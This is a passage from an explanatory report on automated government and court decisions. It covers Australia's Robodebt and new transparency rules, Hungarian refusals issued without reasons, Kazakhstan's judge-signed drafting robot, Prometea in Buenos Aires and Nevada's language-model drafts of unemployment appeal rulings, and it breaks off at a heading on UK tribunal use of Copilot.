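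On 7 September 2026 an independent member of parliament introduced a broader proposal, described in Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would set the same binding rules for all federal authorities. According to a machine-written summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), from the bill tracker OPAX, authorities would have to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and generally could not automate discretionary judgements. Bills from members outside the government seldom become law in Australia.

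From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies and larger companies must describe in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions computer programs make alone and which they substantially help to make, according to Mondaq's *It’s Time To Be More Transparent*. In October 2025, the Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17 percent disclosed in their published information that they did so, and none had published a policy or guidelines on it, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*. Even after December, a person who receives a debt notice won't be able to learn from a general statement in a privacy policy whether a computer calculated that particular debt.

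### Hungarian decisions without reasons

Robodebt claimants could win because a merits tribunal reassessed their earnings. In Hungary, the usual remedy against an authority's decision is a lawsuit. The court reviews the decision's legality, working mainly from the reasons given in it. In *Automation in Action*, Csatlós (2025) examined what happens when a computer has written those reasons. She read closed case files from 2023 and 2024 at the Szeged court, which covers three southern counties, and automated decisions from one county's government office. She warns that the sample is too small to generalise from, though the same central templates are used elsewhere.

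The systems Csatlós studied are rule-based and check an application or an event against data in public registers. Hungarian law lets authorities omit the reasons when they grant everything a person asked for, which does no harm, but she found that refusals had become almost as brief as these approvals.

In one case, an authority automatically ended a parent's childcare benefit. The decision named the child, cited two provisions and stated that "the above-mentioned circumstance" had ended the entitlement, but it mentioned no such circumstance. By law, several circumstances could end the entitlement, including the child's third birthday, the end of compulsory schooling for twins, and the tenth birthday of a child with a long-term illness or disability. The parent, who could see no change in the family's situation, went to court. The authority revealed only in its defence that the benefit had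 ended because the disabled child had turned ten.

The authority was right about the law, and the court could not restore the benefit. But one sentence in the original letter would have prevented the lawsuit, and the parent might have used the time to look for other support. The court reconstructed from the authority's defence what the decision should have contained. According to Csatlós, Hungarian case law does not allow this. If a decision lacks the reasons needed to judge its legality, neither the authority's defence nor the court's judgment can supply them afterwards, and the authority has to repeat the procedure.

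The lack of reasons did more harm in disputes about the electoral register. The system rejected applications because of a misspelt name, a wrong birthplace or the spelling of a town that once belonged to Hungary. Applicants could have sent a corrected form within minutes if they had known about the error, but some learned of it only from the court's ruling, after the deadline had passed. The court typically held that the refusal was lawful because the data did not match, and told the applicant to apply again.

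The system rejected claims for travel costs to medical appointments if the hospital had not recorded the patient's request for reimbursement, even when fellow patients were ready to confirm it. The law allows late entries within eight days after a computer failure, but Csatlós found no case in which anyone had used this rule. The court could do little, because the decision correctly applied the law to an incomplete record.

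Csatlós found only one automated decision in her material that was overturned. The system had refused to pay for a patient's private transport because its data listed the patient as able to use public transport. Medical certificates proved otherwise. The county government office, not a judge, asked the hospital about it, corrected the data and paid. The case suggests that a wrong entry is easiest to correct at the authority, if someone there is willing to check it.

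Hungarian law in many cases lets a person get a human involved early by asking the authority, within five days of an automated decision, to handle the matter again in a full procedure. The decisions often don't mention this right. Speeding fines don't even state that a machine issued them, so a driver has no particular reason to look for it.

In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, the British judge Sales (2024) suggests a firmer response to unexplained decisions. If an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and send it back to a human official. Sales is writing about opaque machine-learning systems, but the Hungarian refusals show that a simple set of rules can be just as opaque to the person who receives its output. His proposal would make the authority bear the consequences of a missing explanation, since only the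 authority can provide one. A longer text would not be enough by itself to count as an explanation, because software can also write a long refusal, as a municipality's software did in a case that reached an Israeli court.

### Who appeals and what a successful appeal corrects

A right of appeal can make full automation safe only if people appeal against wrong decisions. In Robodebt, the tribunal ruled against averaging in 431 cases and accepted it in 114. These 545 rulings amount to about one for every 800 people affected. Some others will have succeeded in the department's internal review, or argued about something else at the tribunal, but in nearly all cases the tribunal never examined the use of averaging.

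There are ordinary reasons for this. A claimant has to suspect that the figure is wrong, and many people assume that an official calculation is correct. She also needs records, time and some confidence with forms. If she owes 600 dollars, paying in instalments may seem easier than going to a hearing. As with German payment orders, people who don't object do not necessarily agree, so the cases that reach a tribunal are a poor sample of the errors.

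The argument also assumes that a successful appeal corrects the error, but an error in the software remains in place for everyone else. Masterton's case shows that an authority can protect the rule from review by correcting the decision against the one person who might get a court to examine it. The authority may be acting in good faith, since a sensible lawyer would also advise settling a weak case.

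Sales points out that bias in an opaque system may be impossible to detect until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to appear. A claimant and the tribunal that hears her case see only one decision, so they may be unable to detect such bias.

An appeal can protect people other than the claimant if someone has to act on the result. The Royal Commission made several recommendations to this end. The new tribunal should publish first-tier social security rulings that contain important conclusions of law, and the welfare authorities should have systems to identify these rulings and bring them to senior officials. The authorities should also generally not collect a debt while the recipient disputes it. Had these rules applied in 2017, Carney's first ruling would have been public, a senior official would have had to read it, and the department would have found it much harder to neither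 appeal nor comply.

None of the three would automatically reopen the files of people who had already paid. To do that, an authority needs to record which rule produced each decision, so that it can find everyone affected by a rule that turns out to be wrong. This is easier with software than with officials, because a database can list every debt based on an average, whereas nobody can trace every file on which a clerk misread a statute.

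Yee-Fui Ng, an Australian legal scholar, proposes adding managerial controls inside agencies to the external checks by courts and parliament, in a book discussed in Australian Public Law's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025). In Robodebt, an internal test on a few hundred real files with known fortnightly earnings would have exposed the flaw in averaging before the first letter went out. But Robodebt also shows the risk of relying on internal controls alone, because the department had legal advice against its method and did not act on it.

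Tribunals, meanwhile, have less time for each case. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that language models have sharply increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Part of that increase is a gain for justice if the models help people who would otherwise have given up. In February 2026 the Australian parliament gave the Administrative Review Tribunal more freedom to decide cases without a hearing (Robbie, 2026, *New laws give ART greater flexibility to decide cases without hearings*). This saves time when the papers are complete, but a claimant whose automated decision gave no usable reasons may not know what to put in them. A tribunal member could have asked her at a hearing.

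## Rulings drafted by software and signed by a judge in Kazakhstan

Courts in Kazakhstan use software to draft whole rulings, which a judge then signs. The fullest description is in *Digital transformation of the judicial system* by Mergaliyev, the chairman of the country's Supreme Court. He writes that the "robot" drafts rulings where the law limits the judge's discretion, such as whether a debtor may leave the country. Unlike a German payment order, which is issued without a judge, a Kazakh draft has no effect until a judge signs it, but how much of a safeguard this is depends on what the judge does to check the draft before signing.

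### The rule on leaving the country

A bailiff who is collecting a debt can bar the debtor from leaving Kazakhstan, but only if a court authorises the ban. The conditions are in Article 33 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Enforcement Proceedings and the Status of Enforcement Agents*. The statute measures debts in monthly calculation indices (MCI), a unit whose value the budget law sets each year. The court may authorise a ban if both of these conditions hold:

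1. The debtor has failed to meet a demand for at least 40 MCI, or has missed periodic payments for more than three months.
2. Five working days have passed since the debtor received proper notice of the ban.

Mergaliyev gives a shorter version, in which the court grants the ban if it finds a debt above 40 MCI and proper advance notice, and otherwise refuses. He leaves out the periodic payments and the five days, and he requires a debt "exceeding" 40 MCIs, where the statute also covers a debt of exactly 40. These simplifications are harmless in a short article, but if the program contained them, it would wrongly refuse a ban against everyone who owed exactly 40 MCI.

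Mergaliyev writes that going through the documents by hand took a lot of work, although the decision raised no legal difficulty. The courts have now linked the relevant databases, and the robot produces a draft within a minute of receiving the material. He acknowledges that this leaves little for the judge, who "does not evaluate evidence, does not apply case law, or examine legal norms".

### Three debtors

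Suppose a woman owes 60 MCI, received proper notice two weeks ago and hasn't paid. The software finds the debt and the notice and drafts the authorisation for a travel ban, which the judge signs. The bailiff's decision then goes electronically to the border guards. A judge who spent an hour on the file would reach the same result, because the law doesn't let the court exempt her for having a good reason to travel. The bailiff can suspend a ban, again with the court's authorisation, if the debtor needs medical treatment abroad, and this exception requires more judgement.

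A second debtor also owed 60 MCI but paid all of it yesterday, so there is no longer any ground for a ban. The draft will reflect this only if the payment has reached the databases. *Применение информационных технологий в казахстанском гражданском судопроизводстве* (Baimoldina, 2024), an article on technology in Kazakh civil courts, reports that the courts' information system connects to 32 outside databases and receives some payment data from banks. The robot could therefore detect some payments, but it might miss one made the day before. If it does, the draft will give her debt as 60 MCI, and the judge will have no reason to doubt the figure.

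If the judge signs, the authorities must lift the ban within one working day after the enforcement proceedings end, which may be too late for someone due to fly that morning. According to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Integrates AI, Digital Technologies to Modernize Legal System*, in February 2025 the justice minister presented plans to automate the lifting of travel restrictions as well.

A partial payment would make this apparently mechanical rule harder to apply. If the woman had reduced her debt from 60 MCI to 39, the answer would depend on whether the threshold applies to the original demand or to what she still owes, and the English translation of the statute allows either reading. A judge could hear arguments about which is correct, but the software applies the reading its designers chose.

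The third debtor owes 60 MCI and doesn't know about the ban, because the bailiff sent the notice to a phone number she gave up last year. If the database records only that the notice was sent, the software may treat the notice requirement as met. To decide whether the notice was proper, someone would have to ask whose number it was and what proves the message arrived, which means weighing evidence, and Mergaliyev says the judge doesn't do that.

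Notaries in Kazakhstan can make certain debts enforceable without a court judgment, and they now do so more than two million times a year. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Biometric Identification and AI Are Being Introduced into Kazakhstan’s Notariat* reports that complaints about timely notice rose as the numbers grew. In response, notaries have sent copies to debtors through the government's mobile app since March 2025. The complaints concern the original debt, not the exit ban, but someone who missed the first notice may well miss the second if both go to the same outdated number.

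### Child support, traffic accidents and administrative disputes

The exit ban falls mainly under civil procedure, even when the debt is a tax or a fine. Child support is also a civil matter, and Mergaliyev writes that the robot drafts child support orders using a similar algorithm, though he doesn't list its conditions. According to Baimoldina, automation helps the courts protect children's rights quickly. Mergaliyev writes that the Code of Civil Procedure now expressly allows the courts' information system to prepare draft documents.

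A drafted child-support order can lead to a drafted exit ban, which a parent can face after missing payments for more than three months. If the first order contains a mistake, such as the wrong income, the mistake can carry over into the second, because software that checks only for arrears does not re-examine the original order. By then two judges will have signed, perhaps without either of them checking the parent's pay slips.

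Administrative offences are minor offences, such as traffic violations, that the state punishes outside the ordinary criminal process. Since August 2024 the courts have automated the handling of cases in which nobody contests the evidence. Mergaliyev gives the example of traffic accidents in which the people involved need a ruling only for an insurance claim. A national register holds the official record of the offence in a standard format. When the case reaches the court, the software turns that record into a draft ruling, and people can receive the signed ruling the same day.

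A robot at a court in the western city of Uralsk registers traffic cases, assigns them to judges and drafts the rulings, according to *Роботы будут распределять дела в суде Уральска*, a local news report by Moy Gorod. The judge checks the data and decides on the penalty. The robot handles cases in which the parties have agreed to a short ruling and asked for an immediate decision without attending. It had registered more than 200 cases when the report appeared.

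Automation is easier to justify for these traffic cases than for the exit ban, because the people involved have agreed to the short procedure and the judge still decides the penalty. But the software drafts the ruling from the official record, so an error in the record carries over into the ruling. A driver who agrees to the procedure to get her insurance money may not read the description of the accident closely.

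Lawsuits against public authorities are a separate category that Mergaliyev doesn't include among the robot's tasks, and they would suit it badly. According to Zakon.kz's *Применение административных процессуальных норм разъяснил Верховный суд*, Supreme Court guidance requires judges in these cases to make up for the claimant's weaker position. They must help her correct formal errors and state her claim clearly, and they gather evidence from authorities and information systems on their own initiative. A judge who only signed a draft based on an authority's data would instead add to the authority's advantage.

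The exit ban becomes a matter for the administrative courts when a debtor challenges it, because lawsuits against bailiffs' decisions are administrative cases. A judge may sign the ban under civil procedure without checking the facts behind the data, but a judge hearing the administrative case must investigate what the bailiff did.

### A third of all cases

Mergaliyev says the courts use robotics to review over a third of cases and "materials". The total includes more than lawsuits, because materials include requests such as a bailiff's application for an exit ban. Orda.kz's *Supreme Court Chair Meets with President Toqayev* reports the 2024 figures he presented to the president as 665,000 out of two million, or about 33%.

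The robot may have drafted fewer than 665,000 rulings. Nail Akhmetzakirov, who heads the courts' administration, writes on Asia Law Portal that roughly a third of cases involve "some form of robotic assistance". Baimoldina reports that the robot also registers cases and assigns them to judges, so the total may include cases in which it drafted nothing.

The share of cases also overstates the share of work, since a judge needs much less time for an exit ban than for a contested lawsuit. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan* (2026), an Oxford overview of AI in criminal justice, reports that the robot can handle up to a quarter of a judge's workload, but doesn't explain how this was measured. Akhmetzakirov says backlogs have fallen but gives no before-and-after figures.

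There is much less evidence about errors. According to Mergaliyev, 98.9% of local court decisions stand as lawful and justified, but that figure covers all kinds of decisions and isn't specific to the robot's drafts. Errors that nobody appeals also don't lower the percentage, and someone who learns of an exit ban at the airport may find it quicker to pay than to appeal.

None of these accounts reports how many drafts judges corrected or refused to sign, or how many appeals against signed ones succeeded. The closest figures concern bailiffs. The Supreme Court of Kazakhstan's *Сот орындаушыларының шешімдерін, әрекеттерін (әрекетсіздігін) даулау бойынша әкімшілік істерді қарау бойынша қысқаша* (2023), a short review of lawsuits against bailiffs, counted 4,360 in the first half of 2023, 3% more than a year earlier. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Информационно-справочные материалы* (2025),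 a briefing for a government meeting, lists 89,000 complaints about debt enforcement for 2024. These totals show that disputes about enforcement are common, but they cover far more than exit bans and don't show whether the drafts are wrong.

The courts could probably produce better figures easily. Akhmetzakirov writes that every step from filing to final decision leaves a verifiable digital trail. If that trail shows when a judge opened and signed each draft, the courts could publish the time in between. A typical time of five seconds would be strong evidence that judges don't check the drafts.

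### The assistant that predicts outcomes

The drafting robot applies fixed conditions, while the AI assistant for judges searches past rulings and predicts how a case may end. Public statements sometimes confuse the two. In Zakon.kz's *Может ли ИИ заменить судей в Арбитражном суде* (2026), a member of parliament says that artificial intelligence drafts standard rulings, which the judge proofreads before deciding and signing. The country's AI law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines AI as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions, and comparing a debt with a threshold hardly fits that definition.

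The assistant developed from Digital Judicial Analytics, a system that Baimoldina dates to 2022 and Mergaliyev to December 2023, when it went into regular operation. The courts have converted more than 15 million rulings into a form that computers can analyse. When a claim arrives, the system finds similar cases, shows how closely they match and tracks them through appeals. It also flags rulings that depart from the usual pattern and predicts the outcome of civil cases. With one click, a judge can get a summary of the claim, a list of the claimant's arguments and possible questions for each side.

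In 2026, Silk Way TV reported that Kazakhstan had almost finished rolling out a digital assistant for judges, after tests in Astana and three regions (*Judge's digital assistant rollout nears completion in Kazakhstan*). The assistant works in Kazakh and Russian and can handle up to a thousand requests at once. Having used AI in civil cases, the courts are now introducing it into administrative justice.

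Officials credit the assistant with more settlements. Mergaliyev writes that in the capital's court, where conciliation judges use one of the assistant's modules, more than 56% of disputes ended in conciliation. He doesn't give the earlier rate, so readers can't tell how much the software contributed. A higher rate might not benefit claimants either, because some may accept a poor settlement after hearing that similar claims usually fail.

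The prediction is visible to judges but not to the parties. Baimoldina criticises this restriction and notes that in 2021 the president called for litigants to benefit from such tools too. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the analytics system was still open only to judges and court staff in July 2026. The restriction adds to the claimant's disadvantage in an administrative case, because an authority that is frequently in court can estimate its chances without the software.

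The courts are also developing software that works more like ChatGPT to draft rulings. Mergaliyev describes a prototype as nearly complete, while Akhmetzakirov says more cautiously that it could one day draft preliminary texts from case materials. Such a tool could draft rulings in cases that do require judgement. The judge would then have to check the reasoning as well as the data, and experiments suggest that it can be hard to set a draft aside.

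### What the signature adds

Mergaliyev argues that the software does not violate the constitution because the judge remains responsible for signing the decision. Akhmetzakirov describes a more active role for judges, who "review, verify, and sign" the drafts. Sidorova and Filin (2026), in *Comparative study of artificial intelligence in judicial activity*, also defend software that assists judges, but argue that replacing people completely would contradict the principles of justice. They count the automated exit bans among the tools Kazakhstan already uses.

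The objection is that signing these drafts is, in practice, full automation. If the result follows from two database entries and the judge checks neither the payment nor the notice, the last person to make a real choice was the one who configured the software. The signature identifies who is answerable for the ruling, but it doesn't mean that anyone considered the debtor's case. It is also unclear how the judge would be held to account. Punishing a judge for missing an error that the draft didn't reveal would be unfair, but if nobody blames the judge, the signature adds little accountability.

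The 1995 constitution, in force when Mergaliyev wrote, required more than a judge's responsibility for the ruling. It also gave everyone the right to be heard in court, and a judge's signature doesn't give the debtor a hearing. A new constitution replaced the 1995 one on 1 July 2026.

The judge's signature may even deprive the debtor of some rights. Kazakhstan's Digital Code took effect in July 2026. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, it defines a fully automated decision as one made without a human "evaluating the circumstances or confirming the result". People subject to such decisions have a right to know that an algorithm was involved, to receive an explanation of the main factors, and to ask for human review if the decision affects their rights. If the Code applies to court rulings and a signature counts as confirming the result, a ruling that a judge signs without looking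 is not fully automated, and the debtor loses these protections. The definition would protect her better if it covered every case in which no human evaluated the circumstances.

A bailiff may be a private practitioner working under an agreement with the creditor, so the law requires a court's consent before that bailiff can ban someone from leaving the country. If the software relies on the bailiff's own record that proper notice reached the debtor, and the judge relies on the software, nobody independent has checked the bailiff.

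Requiring judges to reread every file would restore that check but lose most of the time saved. Instead, the software could flag the draft rulings most likely to be wrong, such as those where the debtor made a recent payment or there is no proof that the debtor opened the notice, and a judge could examine the evidence in those cases. Rulings in clear cases could then be issued without a judge's signature, provided the law classified them as automated and gave the debtor a quick way to reach a judge.

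## Draft opinions in Buenos Aires and draft benefit rulings in Nevada

The Kazakh robot works on cases that a few database entries can settle. Officials in Buenos Aires and Nevada chose disputes that take more explaining. In Buenos Aires these include housing lawsuits against the city, and in Nevada they are appeals by people whom the state has refused unemployment benefits. The Argentine tool, Prometea, fills in templates that lawyers wrote. The Nevada tool uses a language model to compose the text, so it makes different mistakes and reviewers have to check for them differently.

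### How Prometea drafts an opinion

Besides prosecuting crimes, prosecutors in Buenos Aires give the courts written opinions on administrative and tax lawsuits. Judges read these opinions before they rule but are free to reject them. According to Apolitical's *PROMETEA*, routine drafting in cases whose result was already plain left the prosecutors' office little time for cases that needed legal analysis. In 2017 a team led by Juan Corvalán worked with a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires law faculty to build Prometea, an AI system meant to take over the most repetitive drafting. The team trained it on about 300,000 of the office's court documents from 2016 and 2017, of which only about 2,000 were rulings.

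fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's initiative on artificial intelligence, lists four groups of functions: classification and detection, prediction, assistance, and automation. A housing case shows roughly how they fit together. Suppose the city turns down a mother's request for a housing subsidy, she sues, and the case reaches the prosecutor's office on appeal.

1. A staff member gives Prometea the case number. The software reads the earlier rulings in the file and looks for words and phrases typical of each kind of case.
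2. If they match the usual housing dispute, it proposes the kind of opinion the office has given in such disputes before. The bank describes this as prediction "without black box", meaning that a user can see what the match rests on.
3. It asks the staff member for details that the template needs, such as names and dates.
4. It puts the answers into the template and produces a complete opinion.

The prosecutor can change the opinion before signing it, and the judges then decide the case. Two sets of people can therefore check the software's draft before it affects the mother, one more than in Kazakhstan. The judges' check is weaker if they trust the opinion because a prosecutor signed it, and the prosecutor signed it because it looked like all the others.

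### From ninety minutes to one

A UNESCO Chair at an Argentine university summarises the best-known figures on Prometea, which come from a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank. The time needed to prepare a decision in a public tender fell from 90 minutes to one minute. The time for requests to send a case to trial fell from 167 days to 38, and the time for a type of housing case involving third parties fell from 190 days to 42.

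Only the housing figure clearly concerns people suing the state. A tender is a purchase by a public body, and requests for trial appear to belong to the office's work on prosecutions. The 148-day reduction for housing is probably in the working time for a large batch of files, not in the length of a single case. Much of a lawsuit is spent waiting for other people to reply, and faster drafting can't shorten that wait. If so, the mother's own case may have ended only slightly sooner.

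The summary gives percentages for each task but not the number of cases, and the percentages measure only speed. Accuracy is harder to measure for a tool like this. A test could compare the tool's proposed opinions with ones that lawyers write on the same files without seeing the proposals. That would be better than counting how often the prosecutor accepted a proposal, because a busy prosecutor might accept them all, including the wrong ones.

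The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina AI Justice Atlas* says that Prometea automates around half of prosecutors' ordinary workload and "produces rulings". But a prosecutor's opinion is not a ruling, and, as in Kazakhstan, half of the workload could mean half of the documents or half of the hours. In *Prometea* (2020), Corvalán, the system's lead developer, describes the original aim as improving the justice service and speeding it up exponentially. He was well placed to know how the tool worked, but his reputation was also tied to its success.

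It is unclear whether the office still drafts with Prometea in 2026. The Oxford atlas describes it in the present tense, and the development bank's undated page reports that several Argentine jurisdictions use it and a version for Colombia's Constitutional Court is in development. Neither source gives a recent count of opinions. The speed figures are best read as showing what a template tool could do in the late 2010s, before language models could write a plausible opinion without a template.

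### An unemployment appeal in Nevada

Someone in Nevada who disagrees with an unemployment benefits decision can appeal to a referee at the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, which also runs the benefits. The referee holds a hearing where both sides present evidence and testimony, then has 30 days to issue a written decision, as The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* explains. The appeal is in effect a merits review by a tribunal of officials.

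Nevada normally received about 20,000 unemployment claims a week, but during the pandemic it suddenly had 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The backlog of appeals grew to more than 40,000. The department couldn't easily hire enough referees to clear it, because they need to know both state and federal law. It began talking to Google in 2023, and the state's Board of Examiners approved a contract in August 2024.

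The published price of the Nevada project has risen. American City and County's *Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (2024) put the contract at 1 million dollars, and *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a law journal article, put it at roughly 1.38 million. By March 2026 the project total was 2.6 million dollars, of which the state had spent about 1.1 million.

The hearing takes place by video. The software receives the transcript and the documents, and a Google language model drafts a decision that approves, denies or modifies the claim. Nevada uses retrieval-augmented generation instead of training its own model. The software first looks up relevant passages in a database of Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeals, then gives them to the model along with the case. This makes the model more likely to cite a real statute, but because the model still writes the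 sentences, it may describe the statute or the testimony incorrectly.

Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the checks that officials promised. At least one referee would review every draft, then sign and issue it if they agreed with it. If they disagreed, they would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy. A committee would meet to look for bias and invented statements, weekly while the department adjusted the model and quarterly after the launch.

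Investigating each draft that a referee changes could help the department find faults in the software, but it also makes changing a draft more work than signing it, which matters to a referee with twenty to clear. A bad draft that she signs is reviewed only if the claimant appeals. The department could also investigate a random sample of the drafts that referees accepted.

### Whether the tool went live

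The department's statements conflict on whether the tool was already in use. In May 2025 its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that the software was already producing recommended decisions and that the backlog was "pretty much caught up now". The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for an award for state technology projects, reported that the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75%. Yet in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the department planned to start using it "in the coming weeks", after disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch.

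The March account is more believable because it includes an admission that reflects badly on the department. Its director, Christopher Sewell, said that teaching the software to make accurate rulings "is taking a lot longer than we thought". The department had been testing the tool on old appeals, and the earlier statements may have described those tests, or the intended process, as if they were routine work. Referees may also have used the tool on some real appeals in 2025 and then stopped.

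An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent treats the tool as already in use, but relies on the same statements by officials. It is unclear whether referees have issued rulings with it since March, so there is not yet evidence from Nevada of how the design works in practice.

The drop in the backlog is poor evidence for the tool. According to Sewell, the backlog had already fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024. The state had approved the contract only the month before. Referees therefore cleared most of the backlog without the software, so the software can explain only a small part of the improvement that Stanfield described.

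As objective proof, the award entry also cites "external validation from the Department of Justice" for meeting federal deadlines. This may be a slip, because the federal Department of Labor oversees state unemployment insurance.

### Five minutes plus the checking

The most quoted claim is that the tool cuts the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Stanfield said the software takes two minutes and the referee's check takes another three to five. The department's spokesperson later said the human review can add 10 to 30 minutes.

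| Ruling | Without the tool | With the tool, including 10–30 minutes of review |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case | from 10 minutes | 15–35 minutes |
| Case that takes three hours | 180 minutes | 15–35 minutes |

On these figures, the tool would save more than two hours on a hard case but add time to the easiest ones. The overall saving depends on how many appeals are hard and whether half an hour is enough to check a hard one. Stanfield said that a hearing can last up to five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace, a hearing that long produces a transcript of about 45,000 words, which takes about three hours to read. A referee who checks the draft in half an hour, let alone three minutes, doesn't have time to read the whole transcript, so she is comparing the draft with her memory of the hearing.

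She heard the witnesses and questioned them, so her memory puts her in a much better position to check a draft than a Kazakh judge who signs one without having met the debtor. She would probably notice if the draft denied benefits to someone she had found convincing. She is less likely to notice a wrong date or a sentence that attributes one witness's words to another, especially if she has heard thirty other appeals since.

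Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings appear "only" if the review is "very cursory". The argument for the tool is that referees spend much of their time finding the right statute and typing standard paragraphs, which a machine can do without anyone neglecting the evidence. Both may be right about different appeals. Shah's objection is strongest for long hearings with several witnesses, which also account for most of the advertised saving.

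Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment insurance in Colorado and at the federal Department of Labor, viewed the tool more favourably. She argued that referees make mistakes too, and that the tool would be worthwhile if it proved at least as good as a human and referees had the time and support for a thorough review. Delay also harms claimants. Someone entitled to benefit who waits months for a ruling may fall behind on rent and be evicted, which a correct decision later would not reverse.

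### What is known about its errors

Google's contract required 90% of the software's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. The state wanted the real rate to be somewhat higher. At 90%, a thousand appeals would produce a hundred wrong drafts, which the referees would have to find among nine hundred correct ones. Automation bias is a particular risk because each correct draft gives the referees another reason to trust the next one.

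The threshold also applies to the decision, so a draft could count as correct if it reached the right outcome but gave a false statement in its reasons. The database contains earlier appeals, so unless the department removed the ones used for testing, the software could have looked up the answers.

In the tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to use all the documents in an appeal. Sewell said the department had fixed both problems. The department has not said publicly how often either error occurred or how many old appeals it used in the tests.

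In 2024 studies, researchers at Yale and Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that also use retrieval, and Gizmodo reports that these gave incorrect or misleading answers 17 to 33% of the time. The results are of limited use here because models have improved considerably since then, and answering a research question is a different task from summarising a hearing. They do show that a model can get the law wrong even when it can search a database of genuine law.

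Matthew Dahl, who co-wrote that study, warned that officials or a court might struggle to find the source of an error that slips through, because nobody can easily reconstruct how the model reached an answer at a particular moment. The department could at least keep each draft with the ruling the referee signed, which would show whether a false sentence came from the model or the referee.

### Why an invented fact may survive an appeal

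Courts that review decisions by American agencies usually decide for themselves what a statute means, but they defer to the agency's findings of fact, because the official who heard the witnesses was in a better position to judge them. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that on questions of fact, the district court can't substitute its judgment for the referee's. The court may therefore be unable to overturn a ruling that relies on a fact the software invented.

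Nevada's unemployment law supports most of what she says, but claimants can still challenge some findings of fact. Section 612.530 of the Nevada Revised Statutes makes the agency's findings of fact conclusive if evidence supports them and there was no fraud, and it confines the court to questions of law. A claimant can therefore challenge a finding that has no evidence behind it. Before going to court, a claimant can also appeal to the Board of Review, which can weigh the evidence again.

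Suppose a hotel dismisses a receptionist for missing two shifts, and she is entitled to benefits only if she told her supervisor that she was ill. She testifies that she phoned, but the supervisor denies it. The draft ruling denies her benefits, and how easily she can challenge it depends on the kind of mistake it contains.

If a draft ruling says that a claimant received a written warning in March, and no witness or document mentions one, a court can reject that finding for lack of evidence. But somebody first has to notice the error by comparing the ruling with the transcript. A claimant without a lawyer may assume that the warning is in a document she hasn't seen.

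Her position is worse if the draft falsely says that she admitted not phoning, because the supervisor's testimony is evidence that she didn't phone and can support the refusal on its own. Her lawyer can argue that the false admission decided the case, but the court may answer that the referee was entitled to believe the supervisor anyway.

If the draft simply describes the supervisor as the more credible witness, the claimant has almost no chance in court. Reviewing judges defer to the referee on credibility because she saw the witnesses, but that justification holds only if she made up her own mind about them. The software that drafted the finding had only a transcript, which doesn't record a long pause or an evasive look. According to the award entry, the tool will give referees more time to assess credibility. It would be safer to forbid the software to draft credibility findings at all.

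A court can correct a ruling that applies the wrong statute, one of the two errors from Nevada's tests, because that is a question of law. The other error was overlooking a doctor's note. If the referee doesn't notice the omission, the ruling may still stand on the other evidence, even though the note might have changed the referee's mind.

The same mistakes would do less damage in a system with full review of the facts. A German administrative court has to investigate what happened, and an Australian tribunal hears the case again. Nevada uses the software at the one hearing where somebody is supposed to examine the evidence thoroughly, and the later stages largely depend on that examination. A mistake in the first decision on benefits is less dangerous than one in the referee's ruling because the hearing can still correct it.

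The department doesn't ask claimants for consent, and State Senator Dina Neal objects that it is contracting away people's rights "without their knowledge". If each ruling carried a notice that a language model had drafted it, the receptionist would know to check the facts attributed to her. The department could also require the draft to cite the transcript page for every finding. The referee and the claimant could then each take a few minutes to check the five or six findings that decide the case.

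### The unusual case and the invented one

Prometea and the Nevada tool both produce a finished document that a busy official is likely to sign, but they tend to go wrong in different ways. Prometea's templates contain sentences that lawyers wrote and checked in advance, so they won't introduce invented precedents, and if the staff member enters the right date, the opinion will contain it. They go wrong when a case resembles the usual ones but differs in a way that the template has no place for.

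The mother in Buenos Aires might have a son who uses a wheelchair, which would make the city's standard offer of a hostel room useless to her. If the software classifies hers as an ordinary housing case and none of its questions covers disability, the opinion will be accurate but leave out the reason she sued. Checking it for false statements would not reveal the omission, so the prosecutor has to open the file and look for what is missing.

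A language model can discuss the wheelchair if the transcript mentions it, because the model isn't limited to questions written in advance. But it may also write that a doctor confirmed the disability when no doctor testified, and that sentence will read as smoothly as the true ones around it. Nevada's tests suggest that a language model can also leave things out, so a referee has to check the draft for both false statements and omissions.

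Template errors are easier to correct in bulk than invented facts. After one family complains that the housing template ignores disability, the office can rewrite the template and search for earlier opinions that used it. An invented doctor may appear in only one ruling, so correcting that ruling doesn't help the next claimant, whose ruling may contain a different invented fact.

Combining the two might suit routine appeals better than using either alone. Lawyers would write the legal paragraphs, and the referee would write the findings on disputed facts. The language model would pick out the relevant testimony with page references and flag anything the template doesn't cover. This would save less time than generating a full ruling in two minutes, and a referee in a hurry could still copy the model's account of the testimony into her findings.

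## Tribunal judges who use Copilot in the United Kingdom

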